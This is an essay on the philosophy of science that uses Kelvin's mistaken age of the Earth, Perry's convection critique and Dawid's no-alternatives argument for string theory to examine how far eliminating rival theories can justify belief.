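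However, Kepler wrongly explained the law by a force from the rotating Sun that sweeps the planets along, and he could meet the star-size objection only by accepting giant stars that do not exist. He also could not use a meta-empirical argument from the absence of rivals, because Tycho had supplied one. If knowledge requires only a true belief with better support than its rivals, Kepler probably knew that the Earth moves, though he was poorly placed to know that he knew it. If knowledge also requires an answer to the best objection, he did not know it. Astronomers could meet even that stricter requirement by 1729, when they had Newton's mechanics, Bradley's discovery of aberration and a reason to distrust the stars' apparent discs. More than a century later, Bessel measured the parallax that Aristarchus's theory had implied.

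## Kelvin's age of the Earth

Unlike the early Copernicans, who had a true theory they could not prove, the physicist William Thomson (1824–1907; Lord Kelvin from 1892) reached a false conclusion that almost nobody could fault. He calculated the age of the Earth from well-tested laws and careful measurements, but even his highest figure was less than a tenth of the true age. His former assistant John Perry found the weak point in the calculation in 1894 but could not prove that his own, better model was right.

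Kelvin argued against geologists who set no limit to the Earth's past. Charles Lyell and his followers held that slow processes still at work today could form mountains and valleys, given enough time. Kelvin recalled in *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life* that, thirty years earlier, in 1867, he had asked the geologist Andrew Ramsay whether geological history could have run for 10,000 million years, and Ramsay had said yes. Kelvin objected that the Earth constantly loses heat and has a finite store of it. Lyell had suggested that chemical reactions and electric currents could renew the heat in an endless cycle, which Kelvin compared to a clock that winds itself and runs for ever.

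### Dating the Earth by its heat

Rock gets hotter with depth, so heat must be flowing outwards. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, which he read to the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1862, Kelvin used the rate of this increase to estimate the Earth's age. He assumed that the Earth had once been solid and equally hot throughout, that its surface then cooled quickly to about its present temperature, and that heat has since reached the surface only by conduction through rigid, uniform rock.

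Joseph Fourier had worked out how heat spreads through a solid. If *v* is the temperature above that of the surface, *x* the depth and *t* the time since cooling began, then

∂*v*/∂*t* = κ ∂²*v*/∂*x*²

The constant κ, the thermal diffusivity, measures how fast temperature differences even out in a material. For a thick body that starts with a temperature excess *T* everywhere, the solution is

*v* = *T* erf(*x* / 2√(κ*t*))

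Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 at the surface towards 1 far below it. Its slope at zero is 2/√π, so the temperature gradient just below the surface is

*G* = *T* / √(πκ*t*)

Solving for the time gives

*t* = *T*² / (πκ*G*²)

Kelvin took the melting point of rock as 7,000°F, the gradient as 1°F for every 50 feet and the diffusivity as 400 square feet a year. In modern units *T* is about 3,900 K, *G* is 36.5 K per kilometre and κ is 1.18 × 10⁻⁶ m² per second. The formula gives 3.1 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 98 million years.

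In this model only a thin outer layer has cooled. Its thickness is roughly *T*/*G*, or 107 kilometres, and it grows with the square root of time, so a layer twice as thick takes four times as long to form. The gradient falls as the layer thickens, and after 4.5 billion years it would be only 5 or 6 K per kilometre, far below any average that had been measured.

Kelvin knew that his data were poor. The temperature gradient varied from place to place between 1/110 and 1/15 of a degree Fahrenheit per foot, and nobody knew how rock conducts heat near its melting point. He therefore gave a range of 20 million to 400 million years. He also considered obvious objections to his model. It assumed that the whole surface cooled at once, which no natural event could cause, but lava forms a crust that people can walk on within weeks, and a few weeks make no difference to a calculation in millions of years.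 The model also ignored the Earth's curvature, but this mattered little because even after 1,000 million years the cooling would barely have reached below 568 miles.

Better measurements later narrowed the range. Carl Barus, working in a laboratory that the American geologist Clarence King had set up, found that diabase, a rock similar to basalt, melts at 1,100 to 1,170°C. Since the calculated age depends on the square of the starting temperature, lowering that temperature from 3,871°C to 1,200°C would reduce Kelvin's estimate to less than 10 million years. In 1893 King allowed for the effect of pressure on the melting point and estimated 24 million years. In his 1897 address, Kelvin put the age between 20 and 40 million years, "probably much nearer 20 than 40", whereas the modern figure is about 4.5 billion years.

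### Why the answer looked secure

Kelvin had other arguments for a young Earth. The only source he knew of that could have supplied the Sun's energy was gravity, which releases heat as matter falls together. He calculated that the Sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years, and almost certainly for less than 500 million.

A third argument relied on tidal friction, which slows the Earth's rotation. If the Earth had solidified while spinning much faster, it should have kept a larger bulge at the equator than it has. Kelvin concluded that the Earth was probably not solid 1,000 million years ago.

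Some geologists had also arrived at low figures. John Phillips estimated from the thickness of the strata that life on Earth was between 38 and 96 million years old. In 1895 William Sollas put the start of the Cambrian period, when the first abundant animal fossils appear, at less than 17 million years ago, whereas the modern date is about 540 million years ago. King thought the agreement between the estimated ages of the Sun and the Earth shifted the "burden of proof" to those who argued for a longer history.

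Agreement between methods is good evidence when the methods would not all fail for the same reason. But Kelvin's arguments from the Earth's shape and from its heat both assumed that solid rock had stayed rigid for as long as the Earth had existed. His estimate of the Sun's age had a separate error, because nobody in the nineteenth century knew that the Sun gets its energy from nuclear fusion. That estimate agreed with the cooling calculation partly by coincidence.

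### Perry's mobile interior

Perry was an engineer from the north of Ireland who had worked for Kelvin in Glasgow and admired him. He first tried to persuade Kelvin in private and published his criticism in *Nature* in 1895 only after that failed. He wrote that it was hopeless to expect a mistake in Kelvin's arithmetic, so he looked at the assumptions. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, 2007) reconstructs the argument.

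In Kelvin's model the gradient falls because the cold outer layer keeps thickening. Perry saw that the layer would stop thickening if heat moved more easily through the deep interior than through the crust. Convection, in which hot material rises and cooler material sinks, could move heat this way. The solid crust would then be a thin lid, and heat from the whole planet could keep the gradient high. With a lid 50 kilometres thick over a perfectly convecting fluid, Perry found that the measured gradients were compatible with any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

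A simplified calculation with Kelvin's own values shows why the difference is so large. Let the lid have thickness *L* and the Earth radius *R*. The gradient through the lid is *T*/*L*. Heat escapes through the Earth's surface, with area 4π*R*², but comes from its whole volume, 4π*R*³/3. If every cubic metre stores the same amount of heat per degree, the interior cools at the rate

d*T*/d*t* = −3κ*T* / (*RL*)

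The temperature then decays exponentially with a time constant of *RL*/(3κ), about 2.9 billion years for a 50-kilometre lid. The gradient starts at 3,900/50 = 78 K per kilometre and takes about 2.2 billion years to fall to 36.5 K per kilometre. That is more than twenty times the 98 million years that Kelvin's model gives for the same gradient.

Perry had shown that the gradient did not rule out an old Earth, but not that the Earth was old or that its interior moved. Kelvin had evidence against a fluid interior. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* he cited experiments in which melted granite and slate shrank by about a fifth on freezing. A solid crust would therefore have been denser than the liquid below and would have broken up and sunk, so the Earth should have solidified from the bottom up. His study of tides also indicated that the Earth as a whole was more rigid than glass and probably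 more rigid than steel.

Perry answered that rock could be rigid for hours and still flow over millions of years. He pointed out that passages in mines slowly close up and that layers of rock fold. He chose a comparison Kelvin would recognise, writing that rock is not like cobbler's wax, "but 10⁹ years is a long time, and the forces are great!" Kelvin liked to demonstrate that wax flows slowly by putting corks under a layer of it and bullets on top. After a year, the corks had risen through the wax and the bullets had sunk. Geophysicists now think Perry was right about the mantle, the thick layer of rock between the crust and the core. It is solid enough to carry earthquake waves, but it also flows by convection.

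### Why Perry did not prevail

Perry had offered several mechanisms, including convection, and Kelvin attacked the one he could test in a laboratory, that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock. *On the Age of the Earth*, Perry's second letter to *Nature*, worked out how a sphere would cool if its conductivity and heat capacity varied with temperature. Kelvin replied in March 1895 in a letter that is on Scientific American's website as *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*. He reported Robert Weber's measurements on five rocks. Conductivity hardly changed with temperature in basalt and marble, and it fell as temperature rose in rock salt, anhydrite and quartz. Kelvin's own early trials on slate and sandstone also suggested a fall.

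Kelvin's reply was a good answer to the suggestion about conductivity, but it had no bearing on convection, and nobody could run an experiment to see whether rock flows over a billion years. Kelvin wrote as though Perry's case rested mainly on conductivity, and a reader who followed the exchange could reasonably have thought that experiments had settled the dispute.

Perry's conclusion reached newspaper readers in rural New Zealand, where the Tuapeka Times' *Geological Time* reported in July 1895 that the Earth might be enormously older than earlier calculations allowed. But few people who cared about the answer could follow the mathematics. According to England and colleagues, biologists welcomed the result while admitting they did not understand it, and geologists took it as proof that geological intuition was better than simple physics. Perry did not press the matter and went on to other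 work. The clergyman and geophysicist Osmond Fisher had made a similar point about a plastic interior in 1881, with little more success.

Perry therefore could not show in 1895 that the Earth's interior moved, only that Kelvin's limit depended on it staying still. Kelvin should have accepted this and widened his range, because the evidence from tides covered only hours and days, while his calculation needed rock to stay rigid for tens of millions of years.

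### Was radioactivity the mistake?

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium gives off heat. The following year Ernest Rutherford lectured on the Earth's age with Kelvin in the audience. By his own account, Rutherford avoided an awkward moment by saying that Kelvin had limited the age of the Earth provided that no new source of heat was discovered. Many later writers blamed Kelvin's error on radioactivity. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the error as an example of how a risk assessment can go wrong. The paper distinguishes failures of theory, model and calculation, and classifies Kelvin's as a failure of theory because physicists of his day did not know about radioactive decay.

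England and colleagues tested this explanation by working out how Kelvin's estimate would have changed if he had included the missing heat. Radioactive decay inside the Earth produces about 2 × 10¹³ watts, roughly half of the heat that now escapes. But in a rigid Earth, heat travels so slowly that only heat from the outer 100 kilometres or so can affect the surface within 100 million years. That layer contains about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume. If radioactive material were spread evenly, the layer's share would supply only 2 or 3 per cent of the escaping heat, and correcting for it would raise Kelvin's estimate of 98 million years by about 5 million.

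Radioactive elements are concentrated in the crust, where their heat escapes more easily. But a bounding argument, which gives the unknown quantity its most favourable value, shows that including this heat would not bring Kelvin's estimate close to the true age. Suppose that all the Earth's radioactive heat reached the surface and accounted for half of the measured gradient, leaving original heat to account for the other half. Since the age varies as 1/*G*², it would be four times as great, or about 390 million years, which is less than a tenth of the true figure. England and colleagues conclude from a more detailed calculation that the real effect is small. They also found that with the best modern values for the gradient, the diffusivity and the initial temperature, Kelvin's model still gives only 24 to 96 million years.

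Convection was therefore the larger omission. In Ord and colleagues' terms, most of Kelvin's error about the Earth was a failure of the model. Fourier's theory of heat was adequate, but Kelvin applied it to a planet without convection. Their description of a failure of theory fits his error about the Sun much better, because no model built from the physics of the time could have included fusion.

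Radioactivity was still essential to settling the question. Radioactive elements decay at steady rates, and geologists can date a rock by measuring how much of an element has decayed. According to *The Age of the Earth in the Twentieth Century* (2007), the new science produced ages of a few billion years. These dates showed that Kelvin was wrong, though radioactive heat does not explain most of his mistake.

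### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, as Kelvin did when explaining the Earth's heat. He thought continuing chemical reactions were an extremely improbable source. He also considered Siméon Poisson's idea that the solar system had once passed through a hotter region of space. Kelvin calculated that if this had happened between 1,250 and 5,000 years ago, the region would have to have been 25 to 50°F warmer than the Earth's surface is now, which human history rules out. An earlier passage would have required still more heat, and one more than 20,000 years ago would have killed plants and animals. That left heat from the Earth's formation. Kelvin reasoned carefully, but elimination works only if the true explanation is among those considered, and he could not have considered radioactive decay because it had not yet been discovered.

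The philosopher Kyle Stanford made this weakness the basis of a general argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Past scientists repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, but missed very different theories that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. Present-day scientists are probably no better at listing all the serious possibilities, so they should expect many of their own fundamental theories to have unconceived alternatives. These alternatives are ordinary scientific theories of the kind that have replaced earlier ones, unlike René Descartes's evil demon, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, could fake any experience.

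One of Stanford's main examples is heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parent's features to the child. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered the alternative that parent and child might be alike because both developed from the same inherited material.

An older argument, the pessimistic induction, is about the theories themselves. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed successful theories that scientists later rejected, including the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and the theory that light travels through an ether. He argued that if so many successful theories were false, success is a poor sign of truth. Stanford's version is about scientists' limited ability to imagine rival theories. It therefore gives reason to doubt any theory that scientists accepted by elimination,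 even one unlike anything on Laudan's list.

Kelvin's work on the Sun is a clear example of what Stanford describes, but his work on the Earth fits only in part. Nobody seems to have put the right alternative to him in 1862. Perry had done so by 1895, and Kelvin still narrowed his estimate afterwards. From then on, the problem was that scientists neglected an alternative they already had.

### Replies to Stanford's argument

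Some philosophers reply that science has changed too much for its early record to be a guide. Ludwig Fahrbach points out that scientific work has grown exponentially, so most of it is recent, and that the best theories have been stable during this period. More researchers with more varied training and better instruments should also find rival theories that a small Victorian community missed. If they search hard and find none, their failure may be evidence for the accepted theory, as some defenders of string theory maintain.

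Stanford answers that modern science may explore fewer possibilities than its size suggests, because researchers depend on grants, peer review and large shared projects, all of which can discourage work that departs far from accepted ideas. Perry's case partly supports him, since publication in a leading journal did not lead anyone to develop the better model. But the growth of science did eventually help, because the discovery of radioactivity gave scientists a way to date rocks that did not depend on how the Earth cools. They could also compare several elements that decay at different rates. The present estimate of the Earth's age relies much less on eliminating alternatives than Kelvin's did, so Stanford's argument gives little reason to doubt it.

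Other critics accept that theories get overturned but hold that their well-tested parts survive. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argue that scientists should believe the parts of a theory that produce its successes. Kelvin's calculation fits this pattern well, because geophysicists still use his solution for a cooling slab to explain the depth of the sea floor. New floor forms at volcanic ridges, then cools, shrinks and sinks as it moves away. According to England and colleagues, the solution works for most of the sea floor but fails near the ridges, where circulating water carries away heat, and for floor older than about 80 or 90 million years.

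Stanford objects that people usually can't tell which parts of a theory deserved belief until the theory has fallen. In 1862 Kelvin would surely have put the rigidity of the Earth among his well-tested results. In a sense he would have been right, because the Earth still counts as rigid in its response to tides. His mistake was to extend the result to times vastly longer than those he had tested. Scientists can look for this kind of mistake in advance by asking whether anyone has tested each assumption over the range in which the argument uses it. Kelvin could have found the problem with his assumption of rigidity this way, but he could not have learned about nuclear fusion.

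A third group of critics questions the inference from past theories to present ones. Induction needs comparable cases, and a list of famous failures is not a fair sample of past theories. Peter Lewis adds that even a long list of successful but false theories would not show that success is a poor guide to truth, because most proposed theories may be false. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 theories, of which 100 are true, and all the true ones succeed along with 5 per cent of the false ones. A historian could then list 45 successful theories that turned out to be false, yet 100 of the 145 successful theories, or 69 per cent, would be true.

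The numbers are invented, and a historian who thinks false theories succeeded more easily would choose others. But the example shows that the argument depends on the rate of failure among similar theories, which cannot be calculated from a list of failures alone. Kelvin's estimate should be compared with other estimates that extend familiar physics to places or times nobody can reach, rather than with claims that scientists can check in many independent ways, such as the existence of Neptune. Stanford's argument is therefore most convincing when scientists rely on ruling out alternatives and have no separate way to check the result.

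### What a margin of error leaves out

Kelvin's limits gave the Earth's likely age on the assumption that it had cooled as a rigid, uniform solid with no unknown source of heat. Within that model he was cautious, deliberately choosing a high melting point so as not to underestimate the age. But a margin of error calculated inside one model covers only the uncertainties that the model includes. It leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, which Ord and colleagues treat as a separate probability.

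Better data can make this problem harder to see. Kelvin's upper limit for the Earth's age was twenty times his lower limit in 1862, but only twice the lower limit by 1897. The true age is about eleven times the 1862 upper limit and more than a hundred times the 1897 one. The experiments on melting rock were sound and improved his estimate of the starting temperature, but they could not show whether the Earth's interior moved.

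Comparing models is a better test of how much the evidence supports. Perry changed a single assumption and raised the upper limit from tens of millions of years to billions, so most of the uncertainty lay in the choice of model. A physicist in 1895 could have used both results to put the age between 20 million and 3 billion years. That range would have represented the uncertainty far better than Kelvin's did, but the true age would still have been above it.

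## String theory and the argument from missing rivals

No experiment has confirmed string theory, but many physicists trust it partly because decades of work have produced no rival that they consider as good. Kelvin used similar reasoning when he ruled out every other source of the Earth's heat that he could think of, and he still got its age wrong. The philosopher of science Richard Dawid (2017) argues in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* that a long, failed search for rivals can be evidence for a theory. His critics think it may show only that the problem is hard or that too few people have looked elsewhere.

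### A theory beyond the reach of experiment

The Standard Model of particle physics describes the known particles and the electromagnetic, strong nuclear and weak nuclear forces between them. It is a gauge theory, a kind of quantum theory in which forces follow from symmetries of the equations. It leaves out gravity, which general relativity describes. When physicists apply the usual quantum methods to general relativity at very high energies, they get infinite answers. String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings. Different vibrations appear as different particles, and one of them has the properties of the graviton, the particle that would carry gravity.

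Quantum effects of gravity become strong near the Planck energy,

*E* = √(ħ*c*⁵/*G*) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, *c* the speed of light and *G* Newton's constant of gravity. One GeV is roughly the energy stored in the mass of a proton. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV, which is too low by a factor of almost 10¹⁵. With the same magnets, a ring's energy grows in proportion to its size, so reaching the Planck energy would take a ring about 2,500 light-years around. In some versions of the theory strings would show up at lower energies, but no experiment has found them.

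String theory is also unfinished, so physicists cannot yet derive precise predictions that an experiment could test. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid writes that string theorists in the 1990s expected to complete the theory soon. Physicists from rival programmes objected in the early 2000s, and many string theorists now say only that the theory is worth pursuing. Dawid agrees that the hopes of completing it were too high, but he thinks the arguments for it are no weaker than they were 25 years ago.

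### Dawid's three arguments

Dawid's arguments concern a theory's viability, not its truth. A theory is viable within a range of experiments if its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect in that range. Newton's mechanics is viable for building bridges, although it is not strictly true.

The no-alternatives argument starts from the observation that scientists have searched long and hard for another theory that solves a given problem and have not found one. String theorists often call their theory "the only game in town". The meta-inductive argument uses a field's track record. If earlier theories that met certain conditions usually succeeded when physicists tested them, a new theory that meets the same conditions is more likely to succeed too. For string theory, the main precedent is the Standard Model.

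The argument from unexpected explanatory connections applies when a theory developed for one problem also solves others. Physicists first used string theory around 1970 to describe the strong nuclear force, and only later realised that it contained a graviton. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used it to count the internal states of certain idealised black holes. The count matched the entropy that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had found by other means.

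String theory does not predict how well physicists will do at finding rivals, so a failed search is not a test of the theory in the usual sense. Dawid connects the two by adding the hypothesis that few viable alternatives exist. If that is true, scientists will tend to find no rivals, and the theories they do find will tend to succeed. A theory built to solve one problem will also be likely to solve others unexpectedly. For example, if there are ten problems and only two possible theories, which together solve all ten, the theories must solve an average of at least five each. If hundreds of theories were possible, there would be no reason to expect one built for a single problem to solve another.

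Dawid admits that each argument is weak alone. Scientists may have missed the alternatives through lack of skill or effort, a new theory may differ too much from its successful predecessors, and a surprising connection may come from a link between the problems themselves, so that many theories would share it. But the arguments can make up for one another's weaknesses. Theorists who often found the right theory in the past are less likely to be overlooking many alternatives now. Since string theory is much harder than the Standard Model, one might doubt that the same people can still judge which alternatives exist. Dawid answers that they understood string theory well enough to discover the unexpected connections.

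He does not accept physicists' appeals to beauty as a reason to trust a theory, because beauty has no agreed measure and no observation links it to success. He also doubts the philosopher Dean Rickles's suggestion that a theory gains support by inspiring new mathematics. Nineteenth-century mathematicians found spaces with very many dimensions fruitful precisely because those spaces went beyond what seemed physically realistic.

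### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search can raise the probability of a theory. Their model has four quantities:

- *Y* is the number of rivals that meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions about future experiments.
- *T* is the statement that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
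- *F* is the statement that scientists have not found a rival.
- *D* is the difficulty of the problem, which also covers the skill and resources of the scientists.

The number of rivals affects both *T* and *F*, while difficulty affects only *F*. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. For someone who already knows the number of rivals, a failed search says nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
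2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals.
3. Additional rivals never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Additional rivals never make it more likely that the theory is adequate. Scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory from all those that fit the data.
5. At least two different numbers of rivals are possible, and the smaller number makes both a failed search and an adequate theory strictly more likely.

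Let *y*ᵢ be the probability of *i* rivals and *d*ⱼ the probability of difficulty *j*. Let *t*ᵢ be the probability that the theory is adequate if there are *i* rivals, and *f*ᵢⱼ the probability that a search fails with *i* rivals and difficulty *j*. Then

P(*T* and *F*) − P(*T*)P(*F*) = ½ Σ *d*ⱼ *y*ᵢ *y*ₖ (*t*ᵢ − *t*ₖ)(*f*ᵢⱼ − *f*ₖⱼ)

where the sum runs over all values of *i*, *j* and *k*. If *i* is smaller than *k*, neither bracket can be negative, and if *i* is larger, neither can be positive. No term is therefore negative, and the fifth assumption makes at least one positive. The whole sum is positive, so P(*T* | *F*) is greater than P(*T*).

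The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. Suppose there are either no rivals or four, with equal probability. If there are none, the theory is certainly adequate. If there are four, it is one of five equally good candidates and has a 0.2 probability of being adequate. The starting credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Suppose a search would miss all four rivals with probability 0.25. The search then fails with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. When it fails, the probability that there are no rivals rises to 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, and credence in the theory rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. If the problem is so hard that a search would miss all four with probability 0.9, the same failure raises credence only to 0.62.

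In practice nobody knows how hard the problem is. If both levels of difficulty are equally probable, a failed search raises credence in the theory from 0.60 to 0.71 and the probability that the problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.60. The theory gains slightly more in percentage points, but the hypothesis that the problem is hard gains more in proportion, 21 per cent against 18. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may support the hypothesis that the problem is hard more than it supports the theory, and that the comparison depends on how one measures support.

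They suggest using a field's record to set the starting probabilities. Suppose past successes justify a probability of 0.8, rather than 0.5, that there are no rivals. Credence in the theory then starts at 0.84, and a failed search for rivals on the hard problem raises it only to 0.85. Nearly all the confidence comes from the record, so on a problem as hard as quantum gravity, confidence in string theory depends heavily on whether it belongs with the past successes.

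### Does the proof beg the question?

Dawid and colleagues extend the theorem to cover the possibility that every theory has infinitely many rivals, as someone persuaded by Stanford's unconceived alternatives might think. They show that a failed search for rivals still raises the theory's probability for anyone who is not certain that the number is infinite, and they call those who are certain dogmatic sceptics.

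The reply *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument* nevertheless objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it cannot convince anyone who did not already accept non-empirical confirmation. The objection has some force, because the proof assumes that a failed search for rivals is connected to how many rivals exist, and that this number is connected to the theory's adequacy. Anyone who accepts both connections and assigns probabilities to the number of rivals has accepted most of what the theorem proves. An empiricist may refuse to assign those probabilities, arguing that nobody can count theories that nobody has thought of.

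The extended theorem is a reply to a sceptic who assigns credences to the number of rivals, but not to one who thinks there is no basis for doing so. It is useful to the first sceptic because it shows which numbers she would have to dispute.

### Preliminary appraisal and validation

The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, accepts that scientists trust theories before testing them. Kepler, for example, trusted Copernicus's theory before its predictions were better than Ptolemy's. Rovelli calls this "preliminary appraisal" and contrasts it with validation, which makes a theory reliable enough for the whole scientific community to accept. He thinks only empirical evidence can validate a theory, because people become attached to their ideas and collect arguments for them. He argues that medicine made its great advances when doctors stopped trusting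 plausible reasons for a treatment and checked statistically whether patients recovered.

Part of the dispute is about the word "confirm". In Bayesian philosophy, evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all, whereas most scientists use the word for evidence strong enough to settle the matter. Dawid replies that he never meant the second sense. He says that no field of science has ever confirmed a theory conclusively by non-empirical means, and he does not expect physics to do so. He compares non-empirical evidence to testimony, which is not as good as seeing something for oneself but can justify belief when there are many reliable witnesses.

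Rovelli and Dawid still disagree about how to treat theories that spend decades between speculation and proof. Rovelli would not stake his savings on one. Dawid answers that fundamental physics aims at knowledge rather than use, so it matters whether an untested theory is probable. He argues that it is worth knowing that an impact probably killed the dinosaurs, even if nobody can prove it. His point about the value of such knowledge is fair, but it does not show that string theory is probable.

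Rovelli also objects that a theory has no alternatives only under certain assumptions, which may be false. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, which applies quantum theory to space and time without trying to unify all the forces, also call their theory the only game in town.

Rovelli adds that string theorists expected several things that did not happen, including a negative cosmological constant, black holes at CERN and new particles at the LHC. The particles are predicted by supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that gives every known particle a heavier partner. He says that their absence lowers the probability of string theory "dramatically", and he criticises the string theorist Joseph Polchinski for putting it at 98.5 per cent.

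How far confidence in string theory should fall depends on how strongly the theory predicted the particles. Suppose the probability of discovering them was 0.5 if string theory is correct and 0.1 if a rival is. Not finding them then multiplies the odds on string theory by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Someone who started at 50 per cent would drop to 36 per cent, but Polchinski's 98.5 per cent would drop only to 97.3. The failure is evidence against the theory, but a large drop would require a firmer prediction. String theory also allows supersymmetric particles too heavy for the LHC to produce. The larger question is whether Polchinski's starting figure was reasonable, which depends on Dawid's arguments.

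### Weak records and neglected rivals

Another objection is that the meta-inductive argument adds no support of its own, because a new theory normally has to reproduce its predecessor's successful predictions, and scientists already count those in its favour. Dawid's arguments depend on one another, so the failure of one would weaken the others.

The charge of double counting is not quite right. Inherited predictions equally support string theory and any rival that reproduces the Standard Model, so they give no reason to prefer either. The field's record is supposed to indicate how many such rivals exist, which is a different question. But the record has to be fair. Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, points out that a few examples of success are not enough. Historians would have to show that scientists using the same arguments regularly picked successful theories and rarely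 picked failures. Nobody has assembled such a record for Dawid's arguments.

Oriti, who works on quantum gravity, also thinks the premise of the no-alternatives argument is never true, because scientists always have several ideas. They may narrow these to one by defining the problem so that only one theory qualifies, for instance by requiring a theory of quantum gravity to unify all the forces. Or they may set aside the others as underdeveloped, which shows only that theories are hard to develop. In either case, scientists have already judged the theories, and the absence of alternatives adds no further support for the one that remains.

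His remedy is a "principle of proliferation", by which scientists should build and develop as many alternatives as possible, especially when experiments are scarce. He fears that the no-alternatives argument discourages this by strengthening the existing consensus. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, Dawid (2020) replies to his critics that his method is coherent and selective enough to be meaningful, and that taking it seriously is a reason to pursue rival programmes rather than suppress them.

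The worked example supports Dawid on this last point. A failed search raises credence to 0.84 when it would probably have found a rival, but only to 0.62 when it would probably have missed them all, so anyone who wants a strong argument has a reason to want a thorough search. Oriti's practical worry still applies, because if confidence in string theory draws money and students away from its rivals, the search gets weaker while its failure to find a rival looks increasingly impressive.

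### Sakurai's theory of the strong force

One way to judge Dawid's arguments is to apply them to theories whose fate is known. Ruiz de Olano's *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?* examines a theory of the strong nuclear force that Jun Jon Sakurai published in 1960. Sakurai modelled it on the quantum theory of electromagnetism. He took three properties that the strong force appeared to conserve and proposed that each had its own force-carrying particles, five in all.

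Experiments had produced plenty of data, but Sakurai could not calculate precise predictions, because everything beyond the roughest approximation came out infinite. He turned instead to qualitative puzzles that he had not designed the theory to solve. In one, a pion, which is a short-lived particle, collides with a proton or neutron at low energy. The two attract each other when a quantity called their total isospin is 1/2 and repel each other when it is 3/2. In Sakurai's theory the force is proportional to the product of the two particles' isospins, which is −1 in the first case and +1/2 in the second, so the theory explained why one force is attractive and the other repulsive.

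Sakurai argued that the probability of a theory giving ten correct yes-or-no answers by luck is 1 in 1,024, the same as guessing ten independent coin tosses. But the ten answers would be much weaker evidence if several of them followed from a single assumption. A different theory that shared the assumption would get those answers right too, so the calculation doesn't count against rival theories.

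The theory also contradicted itself. Its symmetries required the force-carrying particles to have no mass, while its successful explanations required them to have mass. Sakurai called this perhaps the most serious objection to his theory and hoped that publication would prompt someone to solve it. The theory turned out to be wrong, and physicists now explain the strong force with a different gauge theory.

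Ruiz de Olano concludes that Sakurai used unexpected connections to show that his theory was worth developing, not that it was viable. The theory proved useful because it showed that several gauge forces could coexist in one theory, as they do in the Standard Model. Dawid holds that the strongest reasons for working on a theory are reasons to think it viable. Sakurai's paper is a good counterexample, since a theory can lead to a successful one without being successful itself. It does not refute Dawid's claim that the arguments are strong in combination, because physicists in 1960 had several competing approaches to the strong force, so nobody could have used the no-alternatives argument. But it shows how impressive unexpected connections can look even when a theory is false.

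### The Higgs boson

In 1964 several physicists proposed the Higgs mechanism, a way for force-carrying particles to have mass without spoiling the symmetry of a gauge theory. It did not rescue Sakurai's theory, but it became part of the Standard Model, where it gives mass to the particles that carry the weak force. It also implied that physicists should find at least one new particle, or something that played the same role.

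Dawid and colleagues report that since the 1980s particle physicists had strongly believed that only the Higgs mechanism could account for the data within a gauge theory. They did not trust any particular version of the mechanism. There might have been one Higgs particle or several, each elementary or made of smaller parts. Experiments at the LHC found a Higgs boson in 2012. Dawid considers this a particularly strong example of justified trust in a theory before a direct test.

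The no-alternatives argument succeeded with the Higgs, but it had support there that it lacks in string theory. Experiments had already confirmed much of the surrounding theory, including the existence and masses of the particles that carry the weak force. Physicists also faced a narrower problem, because they needed only the missing part of a theory that worked. A fair record of trust without direct evidence has to include both the Higgs and the supersymmetric particles that many of the same physicists expected at the LHC, which did not appear.

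### Modified gravity

Stars far from the centre of a galaxy move faster than Newton's theory predicts from the visible matter. The speed *V* of a star at distance *R* from a central mass *M* should satisfy *V*² = *GM*/*R*, so it should fall with distance. Instead it levels off. Most cosmologists infer that galaxies contain unseen dark matter. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law of motion instead, in a theory known as modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND. When accelerations are far below *a*₀, about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, his rule becomes

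*a*²/*a*₀ = *GM*/*R*²

For a star on a circular orbit *a* = *V*²/*R*. Substituting this makes *R* cancel, leaving

*V*⁴ = *GMa*₀

The speed no longer depends on distance, and a galaxy that rotates twice as fast should contain sixteen times as much ordinary matter. Astronomers have found a close relation of this kind. This relation is surprising if most of a galaxy's mass is dark matter, because ordinary matter is then only a small part of the mass that controls the rotation.

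In *MOND and meta-empirical theory assessment*, De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) ask why such successes have persuaded so few cosmologists. MOND's defenders have in effect used two of Dawid's arguments. They dismiss dark matter as unfalsifiable, which leaves MOND without alternatives, and they point to the relations in galaxies that MOND predicts. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid reply that being easy to falsify does not make a theory more likely to be viable, so calling dark matter unfalsifiable is not a good reason to exclude it. MOND then has a rival that also explains galaxy clusters and the radiation left over from the early universe, both of which MOND explains badly.

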